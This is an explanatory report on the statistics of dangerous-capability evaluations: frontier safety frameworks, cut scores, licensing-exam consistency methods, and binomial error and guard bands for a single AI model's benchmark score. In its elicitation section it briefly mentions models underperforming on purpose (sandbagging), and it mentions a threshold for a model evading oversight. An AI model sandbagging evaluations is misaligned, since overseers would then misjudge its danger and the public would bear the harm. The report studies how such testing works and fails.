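# How reliably capability evaluations place a single AI model above or below a danger threshold

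## What it means to place a model above or below a danger threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Beforehand, a company defines a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. After testing, the company places the model above or below the threshold, which affects how the company guards the model, who may use it and, at the highest levels, whether development continues.

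Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of at least twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight of these developers state conditions for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

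The three most relevant frameworks define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) groups its thresholds by type of danger and does not rank them.

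| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Adds safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
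| Anthropic: non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Filters dangerous exchanges, controls access, searches for ways around the filters, secures the model |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Releases the model only with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

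Placing a model above a danger threshold has real consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for instance, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. At Anthropic, the consequences are less automatic than they used to be. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised under its earlier policies to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own.

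### From a sentence to a decision

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon. Developers instead describe the danger, work out how it could happen, choose tests that stand in for it, set a passing mark, run the model and give the results to a committee. They can make mistakes at every step, and later steps seldom correct earlier ones.

Danger thresholds use loose terms, such as "meaningful" help and "significantly" help, so two careful assessors could agree on every test result and still place the same model differently. They could also disagree about what to compare the help with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its separate threshold on novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Developers also rewrite their thresholds, which can change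 a model's placement even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new versions of two thresholds since the previous report, one for novel weapons and one for automated AI research.

The next step is a threat model, an account of who would do the harm, by what steps, and what stops them today. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains how developers consult specialists to find "bottlenecks", the missing skills or resources that prevent an attack. If the specialists think the bottleneck is hands-on laboratory skill, the tests will concentrate on that. But if the real obstacle is getting the materials, a model that helps with purchasing would look harmless, and one that merely teaches good laboratory technique would look dangerous.

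The tests are proxies for real-world danger. Of the kinds the Frontier Model Forum describes, the one that requires the fewest resources compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. Other tests examine a single bottleneck. The most realistic are simulations in which novices attempt a harmless version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, including questions on five stages of a biological attack from ideation to release, and adds "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and expert probing when its reviewers want more evidence. Most of the automated tests resemble quizzes about laboratory procedure, which are a distant proxy for whether a person would succeed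 in a laboratory.

Someone then has to choose a cut score, the test score that separates "above" from "below". A developer might pick 70% on a troubleshooting test, but it could not derive 70% rather than 60% or 80% from the phrase "meaningful help". If the right cut score is 60%, a model that scores 65% will be wrongly placed below the threshold, even if its score was measured perfectly. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand, and Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the danger threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. This leaves it free to adopt better tests as they appear, but it gives up the main protection of a cut score chosen in advance, which is that nobody can move it after seeing the result.

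The observed score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a score might understate a model's ability because the model refused to answer, was sensitive to how testers phrased a question, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

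Finally, people decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Human judgement can correct for a bad test if, for example, a committee knows that a benchmark was faulty. But when a model stays under the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's committee may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. A false positive therefore has a decent chance of being caught, because a high score prompts a second look, but a model that scores too low may never get one.

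### Random error, systematic error and the wrong test

If a model would solve 60% of all the tasks a test designer could fairly have written, its true score is 60%. On 50 of those tasks, drawn independently, its observed score will typically be about seven percentage points above or below that. With 200 tasks, the typical gap shrinks to about three and a half points. This gap is called random error, and it arises because a different set of tasks would have given a different score. Statisticians can estimate its size from the test results.

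Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time. A model that declines to answer a fifth of the biology questions loses those points on every run, so averaging a hundred runs gives a precise score that is still too low. The error can also raise the score, as when test questions have leaked into the training data and the model has in effect memorised the answers. If the testers elicit poorly on every version of the test, even the true score is too low, because it is only an average over those versions. Testers cannot detect these errors from the scores alone and need other methods, such as trying more effective prompts, reading the transcripts or retraining the model to stop refusing.

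If a proxy is invalid, a test can be precise and unbiased and still not measure the danger. For example, a model can answer textbook virology questions very well but be of little use to a novice whose cell culture is failing. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about the opposite case, in which a model has unremarkable general benchmark scores but a new ability, such as assisting with laboratory work through images or sound, that may deserve a thorough assessment. Only a test closer to the real task fixes this problem, not a longer test of the same kind or better elicitation. Developers have fewer realistic tests because they are slow and expensive.

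### Missed danger and false alarm

All these errors lead the developer either to place a model below the capability threshold when the model is actually above it (a missed danger, or false negative), or to place it above the threshold when it is actually below (a false alarm, or false positive).

The two kinds of error harm different people. A missed danger mostly harms the public, who had no part in the decision and may learn of the danger only from an attack. Some of that harm is irreversible. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but once other people have the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can remove the safeguards. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and computing power, and it also hinders legitimate users, such as a biologist whose harmless question triggers a filter.

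OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of what a developer gives up when a model might be above a danger threshold. After a security incident, and with early signs that its coming model Astra might be at the Critical level, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, but a false alarm would have caused much the same delay and overhead.

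Anthropic argues against accepting too many false alarms to avoid one missed danger. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones lead development, and the world may end up less safe. This argument has some force when placing a model above the threshold leads to a long pause, but much less when it leads to a filter and better security. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it bears the full burden of its own false alarms but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a missed danger. With a given test, a developer can change the balance between the two errors only by moving the cut score. Lowering it means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and reducing both at once requires a better test.

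### "We cannot rule it out" and "it has crossed"

Suppose the cut score is 60%, the model scores 57%, and the uncertainty is ten points either way. The developer has not shown whether the model is above or below the cut score.

Testers can show that a model is above a danger threshold by documenting that it has the dangerous capability, and a few well-documented successes at the real task can be enough. Showing that a model is below the threshold is harder, because a failed attempt counts as evidence only to the extent that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would, with comparable tools, time and retraining. Between these two findings is a third, that testers cannot rule the capability out. This means they lack the evidence to place the model below the threshold, and it does not show that the model has crossed it.

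On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that after further evaluations it believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI did not wait for the stronger finding before acting. It reported that by mid-August, work involving Astra already required its strictest security.

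Google goes further by making doubt enough to reach one of its Tracked Capability Levels, which concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level if its abilities mean Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. A developer that treats every "cannot rule it out" finding as a crossing will err mostly toward false alarms, while one that waits for proof will err mostly toward missed dangers.

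### How a model differs from an exam candidate

Boards that license doctors or pilots face a similar problem, since they must use an imperfect test to decide whether each candidate passes. Their methods only partly apply to AI models.

A model is easier to retest than a person, who gets tired and remembers the questions. A developer can start a fresh copy of the model as often as it likes and pay only for the computing. But running the same 50 tasks a hundred times shows only how much the model's results vary on those tasks. How it would have done on 50 other tasks remains unknown, and that usually matters more for placing the model above or below the threshold.

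Reliability statistics that depend on a large and varied group of test-takers are hard to apply to AI models. An exam board can use results from thousands of candidates who take the same exam to estimate decision consistency, the probability that two equivalent tests would place a candidate on the same side of the cut score. Only a handful of AI models are near any given danger threshold at one time, and many of them are closely related models from the same few companies.

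A test result also doesn't cover abilities that a model gains later. New software around the model, or further training by its users, can let it do more within weeks. OpenAI therefore sees reason to apply its framework again when it significantly changes how it offers a model, for example by letting customers train it further. Google checks later versions for material gains in capability.

Models improve so quickly that it is uncertain whether a single model is the right thing to judge. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two Anthropic documents dated one day apart in November 2026. In one, Anthropic stated that its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, it announced that the company had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the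 models it expected to build next.

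## How licensing exams estimate wrong pass and fail decisions

A licensing exam leads to much the same kind of decision as a test for dangerous capabilities. The exam board sets a cut score, and would-be lawyers or teachers who score below it don't get a license. Some of these decisions are wrong, because a candidate's score on one version of the exam differs by chance from their true score. Since the 1970s, specialists in educational measurement have been estimating how often these wrong decisions occur.

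An exam board protects the public by failing people who aren't competent, so its harmful error is a score that is too high. In AI testing, the harmful error is a score that is too low, because the developer then misses a danger, but the arithmetic is the same. This arithmetic covers only random error, so an exam that tests the wrong skills could still make perfectly consistent decisions.

### Consistency and accuracy from one sitting

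Decision accuracy is the probability that an exam places a candidate on the same side of the passing score as her true score, while decision consistency is the probability that two equivalent versions of the exam give her the same result. Suppose a candidate's true score is slightly below the passing score and she has a 90% chance of failing. The accuracy of the decision about her is 90%. She would fail both versions 81% of the time and pass both 1% of the time, so the consistency is 82%. Consistency is lower than accuracy because an error on either version can make the results disagree, even though it also counts the cases in which both versions wrongly pass her.

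The obvious way to measure consistency is to have everyone sit the exam twice, but Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, notes that such data are rare. People who have passed a bar exam don't want to take another, and people who have failed study before trying again, so their next result partly reflects what they have learned since. Accuracy is even harder to measure because nobody can observe a true score. Statisticians therefore take the results of a single sitting, estimate how much chance contributed to them, and predict how the same candidates would have done on a hypothetical second version.

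### How the Livingston and Lewis procedure works

*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1995) describes a way to make this prediction that also works for exams that mix multiple-choice questions with essays. *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) applies it to bar exam results from two American jurisdictions. In the first, candidates answered 200 multiple-choice questions and wrote ten essays, each marked from 1 to 12, so totals could range from 10 to 320. The average total was 197, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 26. The paper uses a hypothetical cut score of 208 (65% of the maximum), and 36.5% of candidates reached it.

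The procedure also needs the exam's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores (the standard deviation squared) that comes from real differences between candidates rather than from chance. In this jurisdiction it was 0.87.

The first step is to translate the exam into a simpler one. A total that combines essays and multiple-choice questions is awkward to model, so Livingston and Lewis calculate an effective test length, the number of separate right-or-wrong questions that would measure candidates equally precisely:

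effective test length = [(mean − min)(max − mean) − reliability × variance] ÷ [variance × (1 − reliability)]

Here min and max are the lowest and highest possible scores. The denominator is the error variance of the real exam. The numerator is the error variance the exam would have if it were a single right-or-wrong question, scored min for a wrong answer and max for a right one. Error variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so the fraction gives the number of questions.

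For the first jurisdiction, the formula gives an effective length of about 242 questions. Wan and colleagues' fitted scores correspond to a length of only 54, which is the formula's result when the minimum and maximum are set to the lowest and highest scores anyone actually got, 113 and 264. The difference matters little for the end result. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, found that the choice of minimum and maximum strongly affects the effective length but has little effect on the estimates of consistency and accuracy. In most of their checks, those estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values.

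The next step is to estimate how true scores vary across the candidates. Observed scores are more spread out than true scores because chance adds variation. The procedure removes this extra spread and fits a curve, the four-parameter beta distribution, to what remains. Two parameters set the curve's shape and the other two set the lowest and highest true scores it covers, so the curve can be lopsided or stop short of a perfect score.

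The next step is to model how candidates would score on an imaginary second version of the exam. For a given true score, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, as if the candidate tossed a weighted coin once for each question. On the 54-question scale, the cut score corresponds to 34 right answers. A candidate whose true score is 55% on this scale should fail, but would reach 34 about 15% of the time. This candidate would therefore get the same result on two versions about three times in four (0.15² + 0.85²).

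Finally, the procedure averages these probabilities over the whole curve of true scores and adjusts the result so that the predicted pass rate matches the real one. This produces a two-by-two table. For every 1,000 candidates in the first jurisdiction, Wan and colleagues' estimates work out as follows:

| | Pass the second version | Fail the second version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first version | 288 | 77 | 365 |
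| Fail the first version | 77 | 558 | 635 |

The 288 candidates who pass both versions and the 558 who fail both give a consistency of 84.6%. However, of the 365 who pass the first version, 77 would fail the second, which is more than one in five.

To estimate decision accuracy, the statistician replaces the score on the second version of the exam with the true score. The table then shows correct passes, correct fails, wrong passes and wrong fails. Wrong passes may be more or less common than wrong fails.

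### Correcting for agreement by luck

If an exam fails 95% of candidates at random, two versions of it will still agree about 90% of the time. An index called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pc) ÷ (1 − Pc)

P is the decision consistency, and Pc is the agreement expected if the two results were unrelated. Kappa is 0 when the results agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In the bar example, two versions with the same pass rate but unrelated results would agree 54% of the time (0.365² + 0.635²), which makes kappa 0.67.

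Correcting for chance agreement can make an exam look much less consistent. Wan and colleagues also simulated exams, including a short one with 25 multiple-choice questions, two essays and a cut score of 80%. Its consistency was 87%, but its kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that about a tenth of the simulated candidates passed, and that roughly two thirds of those who passed would have failed a second version. Nearly all the agreement came from candidates who failed both versions.

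### What raises and lowers the estimates

For 29 teacher certification tests, estimates of decision accuracy ranged from 0.827 to 0.999, and of decision consistency from 0.760 to 0.999. On the least consistent test, about one candidate in four would have got a different result on a second version. Both estimates were higher where the cut score was further from the average score. They depend as much on the candidates as on the test, because even a crude exam will pass people twice if nearly all of them are far above the cut. Both estimates were also higher for tests with only multiple-choice questions than for tests with written answers.

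The method of estimation matters too. Wan and colleagues compared five procedures on the bar exam results from both jurisdictions:

| Procedure | How it predicts the second version | Consistency, jurisdiction 1 | Consistency, jurisdiction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Assumes that scores on the two versions follow a joint bell curve | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Livingston–Lewis | Fits a curve of true scores and adds binomial error | 84.6% | 83.6% |
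| Breyer–Lewis | Splits the exam into halves and scales up their agreement | 86.6% | 85.3% |
| Bootstrap | Redraws each candidate's own answers at random, many times | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Compound multinomial | Calculates the result of such redraws with a formula | 86.7% | 85.4% |

The procedures' estimates differ by only two or three percentage points, but this was a long exam. To find out which procedures were right, Wan and colleagues simulated 1,000 candidates and exams of eight lengths, then drew pairs of versions and counted how often the decisions agreed. On short exams with a cut score near the average, the bootstrap and the compound multinomial procedure overstated consistency by up to seven or eight points. Both treat each candidate's observed score as the true score. Because observed scores are more spread out than true scores, candidates seem further from the cut than they are,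 and the decisions about them seem less likely to change on another version. The researchers corrected for this by moving each score towards the group's average, which removed most of the error in the simulations and lowered the bootstrap estimate for the first jurisdiction from 86.7% to 85.7%.

The length of the exam and the position of the cut score had larger effects. In one set of simulations with the cut score at 65%, close to the average score, consistency rose from 70% on the shortest exam to 86% on the longest, which had 200 multiple-choice questions and ten essays. Moving the cut score on that exam to 80% increased consistency to 96% without improving the questions. Sorting candidates into four grades instead of two lowered it to 77%.

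A board can also get a higher figure by comparing its actual decision with one imaginary version, instead of comparing two imaginary versions. This raises the bootstrap estimate for the first jurisdiction to 90.5%. Wan and colleagues explain that random error has twice the influence when both versions are imaginary. A reader who sees "90% consistent" would need to know which comparison the board made.

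### The candidate near the cut score

All these figures describe a group. For one candidate, the useful quantity is the conditional standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between observed and true score at a particular point on the scale. If each question is worth one mark and the questions are a random sample of those the examiners could have asked, the binomial model gives it as

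standard error = √(x(n − x) ÷ (n − 1))

where n is the number of questions and x the number the candidate answered correctly. Dividing by n − 1 rather than n makes up for using the observed score in place of the unknown true one. A candidate with 30 right answers out of 50 has a standard error of √(30 × 20 ÷ 49), or 3.5 questions, which is seven percentage points. For a candidate with 45 right answers, it is 2.1 questions.

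Suppose the cut score is 33. The candidate with 45 is more than five standard errors above it and would have passed even with any plausible amount of bad luck. The candidate with 30 is less than one standard error below it and might well have passed another version. The size of the error therefore matters most at the cut score, where it is 3.4 questions in this example. Farther from the cut score, an error of the same size changes the score but seldom the decision.

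Brennan and Wan (2004), in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*, show how to calculate decision consistency for one person. If p is the candidate's probability of passing, two versions of the exam give the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is lowest, at 50%, when p is one half, which is roughly the case for a candidate whose true score is at the cut. A longer exam doesn't make the decision about that candidate more consistent, but it narrows the range of true scores for which the decision is close to a coin toss.

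Lee, Hanson and Brennan (2000), in *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories*, found this pattern in tests of job skills with about 30 questions each. The probability of an inconsistent decision peaked near each cut score and fell on either side. On one test, which sorted people into five levels, a person with a true score of 60% had about a 70% chance of being placed in the right level, a 25% chance of being placed too high and a 5% chance of being placed too low. At a true score of 84%, just under the next cut score, a person was more likely to be placed one level too high than in the right one.

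### Why a high average can mislead

The main objection to consistency and accuracy figures is that they average over everyone who sat the exam. In *What is decision consistency?*, the psychometrician Nathan Thompson points out that most candidates are not near the cut score, which inflates the figures. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are so far from the cut score that two versions of the exam would give them the same pass or fail decision 99% of the time. For the other 100, the decisions would match 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The exam's overall consistency would be 94.6%, which greatly overstates the consistency for borderline candidates.

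How much this matters depends on the exam. In Wan and colleagues' first jurisdiction, the average standard error works out at just under ten points. Scores roughly followed a bell curve, which would put about a quarter of the candidates within that distance of the cut. The consistency of 85% therefore reflects many difficult cases. The 0.999 at the top of the range for teacher tests probably reflects very few, and is almost no evidence of how well that test would classify a borderline teacher.

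The usual response is to report the conditional standard error at the cut score as well. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have jointly published the American testing standards since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Under the 2014 edition, test makers should estimate the percentage of candidates who would get the same classification twice, and report standard errors near each cut score. Precision should be greater where a decision is hard to reverse.

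Mountain Measurement's *A Review of the Newly Adopted NCCA Standards* calls these standards aspirational. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) is stricter and accredits only certification programmes that meet every one of its standards. According to Thompson, NCCA requires a yearly figure for the decision consistency of every exam form in use. Boards that use item response theory, a family of models that accounts for the difficulty of each question, may instead report the conditional standard error at the cut score. Some boards also use these models to run adaptive exams, which can concentrate their questions near the cut score.

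Once a licensing board has chosen a cut score, a candidate can still end up on the wrong side of it through an unlucky selection of questions. This error is statistical, although Gregory Stone rejects the idea of a statistically "false" pass or fail. In James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, he argues that a cut score expresses a judgement about what candidates should master, and that disagreeing with this judgement doesn't make a result false. He is right that no formula can determine where the cut score belongs.

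### What carries over to a single AI model

Most of the Livingston and Lewis procedure cannot be applied when the only candidate is one AI model, because reliability, the variance of scores and the distribution of true scores all describe a group. Kappa also describes a group, since chance agreement depends on the group's pass rate. Lee and colleagues write that kappa is "not applicable to a particular individual examinee".

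A developer could assemble a group by pooling results from many old and new models, but that would make the test look more reliable than it is. Exam statisticians see the same problem when they calculate reliability for pupils from several grades together. The figure comes out too high because it is easy to tell a ten-year-old from a fifteen-year-old. Similarly, a benchmark may easily separate models released three years apart but fail to separate a model just below a danger threshold from one just above it.

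The lack of a group also limits what a developer can conclude from a score. The binomial model can be used to calculate how often an AI model with a true score of 65% would score below 60%. But the developer wants to know how likely it is that a model that scored below 60% has a true score above that. Calculating this requires knowing how common the various true scores are among comparable candidates, which an exam board gets from its fitted curve. The documentation of *LL.CA*, a version of the procedure for the statistical language R, describes an option to enter a curve by hand in place of candidates' results. A developer could enter an assumed curve, but the result would then depend partly on the assumption.

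The conditional standard error can be applied directly to a single AI model, since it needs only the number of tasks and the number the model solved. Brennan and Wan's calculation for one candidate can also be applied, since it makes no assumption about how true scores vary across a group. Both use the binomial model, which assumes that the tasks are independent draws from everything the test could have covered. If many tasks resemble one another, the real error is larger than the calculated one.

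Brennan and Wan's calculation also tends to overestimate consistency near the cut score. If a model's true score is exactly at the cut, the real consistency is about 50%. But its observed score will usually be somewhat above or below the cut, and treating that as the true score gives a higher figure. Wan and colleagues could correct for this by pulling scores towards the group's average, which a single model doesn't have.

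The rule for combining several tests affects the reliability of the overall decision, for models as well as people. In one university course, students had to pass three parts, each with a reliability above 0.75, yet kappa for the overall decision was only about 0.5. With two repeats of each part allowed, only about half of the students who fell short of the requirements would have failed the course. A developer uses the same type of rule if it counts a model as dangerous only when the model reaches the cut score on all of several tests. An unluckily low score on any one test is then enough for the developer to miss a dangerous model.

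In their 2014 standards, the three American associations recommend estimating consistency directly, by testing twice, wherever that is feasible. It hardly ever is for a bar exam, but a developer with a second, equivalent set of tasks can run the model on both and compare the decisions. One comparison can't establish a rate of agreement, but if the model falls on different sides of the cut score on the two sets, the developer learns that the first result alone was not enough to base a decision on.

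## One model, one benchmark, one cut score

The binomial model can show how often chance alone would put a single AI model on the wrong side of a cut score. In a hypothetical example, a company gives an AI model 100 tasks, each of which it either solves or fails. The company places the model above the capability threshold if it solves at least 50 tasks, and below it otherwise.

Suppose the tasks measure the right ability, 50 is the right cut score, and the testers have gotten the model to perform at its best. The only remaining source of error is which 100 tasks the company happened to write. The true score then equals the model's true success rate, or true rate for short.

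### 100 independent tasks

The usual starting point for the statistics of language model tests is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and recommends publishing a standard error next to every score:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. This formula is almost the same as the one exam boards use for the conditional standard error. For a score near 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is five percentage points, so if the cut score is 50%, a model with a true success rate of 55% is only one standard error above it.

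To get the exact chance of missing such a model, one adds up the binomial probabilities of every score from 0 to 49:

P(missed) = Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 49

where p is the true rate and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k tasks the model solves. If a test misses the model with probability m, two equivalent tests both miss it with probability m², and their decision consistency, as for a single exam candidate, is m² + (1 − m)².

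| True rate | One test misses the model | Two tests agree | Both tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 50% | 21% |
| 52% | 31% | 57% | 9% |
| 55% | 13% | 77% | 2% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 97% | 0.03% |

A model whose true rate is exactly at the cut scores below it 46% of the time, rather than 50%, because a score of exactly 50 counts as above. The company would wrongly flag a model with a true rate of 45% about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% about 3% of the time.

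With 100 independent tasks, there is a serious risk that chance will put a model on the wrong side of the cut score if its true score is within about five points of it, and a small risk if it is ten points away. Whether that is reliable enough depends on how much more dangerous a model that scores 60% is than one that scores 50%, which this calculation doesn't measure.

The calculation doesn't require tasks to be equally hard, only that they be independent random draws. Van der Linden (1979), in *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty*, considers a candidate who always solves some tasks and always fails the others. Testing this candidate is like drawing marbles from a vase of red and white ones, and the binomial model holds however much the tasks vary in difficulty.

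Many analysts skip the binomial sum and use a bell curve, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this shortcut for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on thousands of small simulated benchmarks, with known true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100%. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and a smaller share of the time with fewer questions.

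The bell-curve shortcut makes little difference in the constructed case. For a model that solves 45 tasks, it gives an interval from 35.2% to 54.8%, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 35.6% to 54.8%. The shortcut fails badly near 0 and 100%. If a company sets its cut score at 10% on a test of 20 very hard tasks and the model solves none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bell curve implies complete certainty that the model is below the cut. But a model with a true rate of 10% would fail all 20 tasks about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the Wilson interval extends to 16%. Tests of rare and dangerous abilities are often short and very hard, so this error is realistic.

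### Tasks that resemble one another

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the company wrote only 25 different problems and made four versions of each, so alike that a model solves either all four or none. The test still has 100 tasks, but its effective sample size is 25. To reach the cut score, the model has to solve 13 of the 25 problems.

The chance of missing a model with a true rate of 55% rises from 13% to about 31%. For a model at 60%, it rises from under 2% to about 15%. Two equivalent tests would agree only 57% of the time on the first model and 74% on the second. Readers can't detect this change from the headline score, which could be 52 out of 100 in either case.

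Real tasks seldom resemble each other this closely. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. If the tasks come in groups of m, then

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of four and ρ = 1, 100 tasks count as 25 independent tasks. Ten groups of ten tasks with ρ = 1/3 also count as 25, but there the binomial sum with n = 25 is only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls it a "first-order heuristic" and prefers to model the correlation directly where it is large.

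On some benchmarks, the loss in effective sample size is much greater than fourfold. Miller recalculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found them about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. Effective sample size shrinks with the square of that increase, so DROP's 9,622 questions were worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged 0.896. The benchmark's roughly 5,000 questions are therefore worth about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 75% grows from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

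Other benchmarks lose little information when tasks share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. For the typical AI system, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results. Even so, 40 tasks from just two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The loss has to be estimated from data rather than from a list of tasks, and it differs between models even on the same benchmark.

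Qiu estimated the correlation from ten earlier systems and used it to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. For the median system, the predictions were usually within a few percent. Predictions based on only three earlier systems were nearly as accurate. A developer that keeps task-by-task results from its last few models therefore already has most of the data it needs to make such predictions.

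### More runs or more kinds of task

The cheapest response to an uncertain score is to run the same tasks again. This helps with only part of the problem. Miller splits the variance of a score in two:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs) ÷ n

Running every task K times and averaging the results divides the variance between runs by K but doesn't change the variance between tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For 100 independent tasks, more runs can reduce the standard error from 5 points to about 2.9 at best.

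In the case of the 25 problems, running the tasks again would not change the score, because the model always solves the problems it can solve and always fails the others. A thousand runs would give 100,000 results, and an analyst who counted them as independent would report a tiny standard error around a score that could easily be ten points off.

Writing more versions of the same problems helps almost as little. If the company doubles the test by adding ten tasks to each of the ten groups of ten, with ρ = 1/3, the effective sample size rises only from 25 to 27. It can never exceed 30, however many tasks the company adds to those groups. If the company instead writes ten new groups of ten, the effective sample size doubles to 50 and the standard error falls from 10 points to about 7.

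Qiu found the same thing in practice with GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates and fills each with different details. He tested a small language model on 100 problems at a time. Even with 16 attempts at each problem, the score typically varied by 9.2 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when they came from 100. Confidence intervals that ignored the grouping by template contained the true score only about half the time. Going from five to ten problems per template reduced the variation by only about 2%.

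Better statistics can only partly fix the ten-template test. One common method redraws whole templates at random from the test itself, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that standard errors adjusted for grouping were unreliable on small tests, and that only a model that explicitly represented the grouping had the right coverage. With so few groups, a test contains little information about how much groups differ. Qiu got coverage close to 95% by taking that information from other data, but this doesn't make the interval narrower. The company needs new kinds of task to narrow it, and these are expensive for dangerous abilities because specialists have to devise each one.

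### A guard band and its price

A company that cares more about missed dangers than false alarms can leave a margin. It might decide, for example, that a model exactly at the cut should be placed below the threshold at most 5% of the time. Such a model's score has a standard error of about 5 tasks, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its middle, so the line should be at 50 − 1.645 × 5, or about 41.8. Exact binomial sums confirm this, since a model with a true rate of 50% solves 41 or fewer tasks 4.4% of the time and 42 or fewer 6.7% of the time. The company should therefore place a model below the threshold only if it solves 41 or fewer. Scores from 42 to 49 form the guard band, where the company treats the model as if it were above the threshold.

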